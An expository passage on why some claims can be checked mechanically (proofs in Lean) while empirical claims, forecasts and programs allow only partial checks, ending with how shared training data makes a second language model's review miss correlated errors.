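The proof checker Lean can check a proof because the proof and the rules are completely written down. A claim about someone's birthday, a drug or next year's inflation depends on facts outside the text, so a program can't settle it by examining the answer. Someone has to consult a record, run an experiment or wait. Records can contain mistakes, and an experiment on some patients supports a conclusion about others only by induction. Waiting shows whether an event happened, but a forecast of 70% is consistent with either outcome, so judging a model's probabilities takes many forecasts.

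Many tasks allow partial checks. A programmer can run a program on test cases, but the program may still fail on inputs that the tests leave out. A reader can look up a quotation to confirm its wording, but this doesn't show that the quoted claim is true.

A second language model can also review an answer. If two models were each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors were independent, they would agree on a wrong answer 1% of the time. But if both learned from the same web pages, they may have learned the same falsehoods. In the worst case, they are wrong about the same questions, so they agree on a wrong answer 10% of the time and the review catches no errors.
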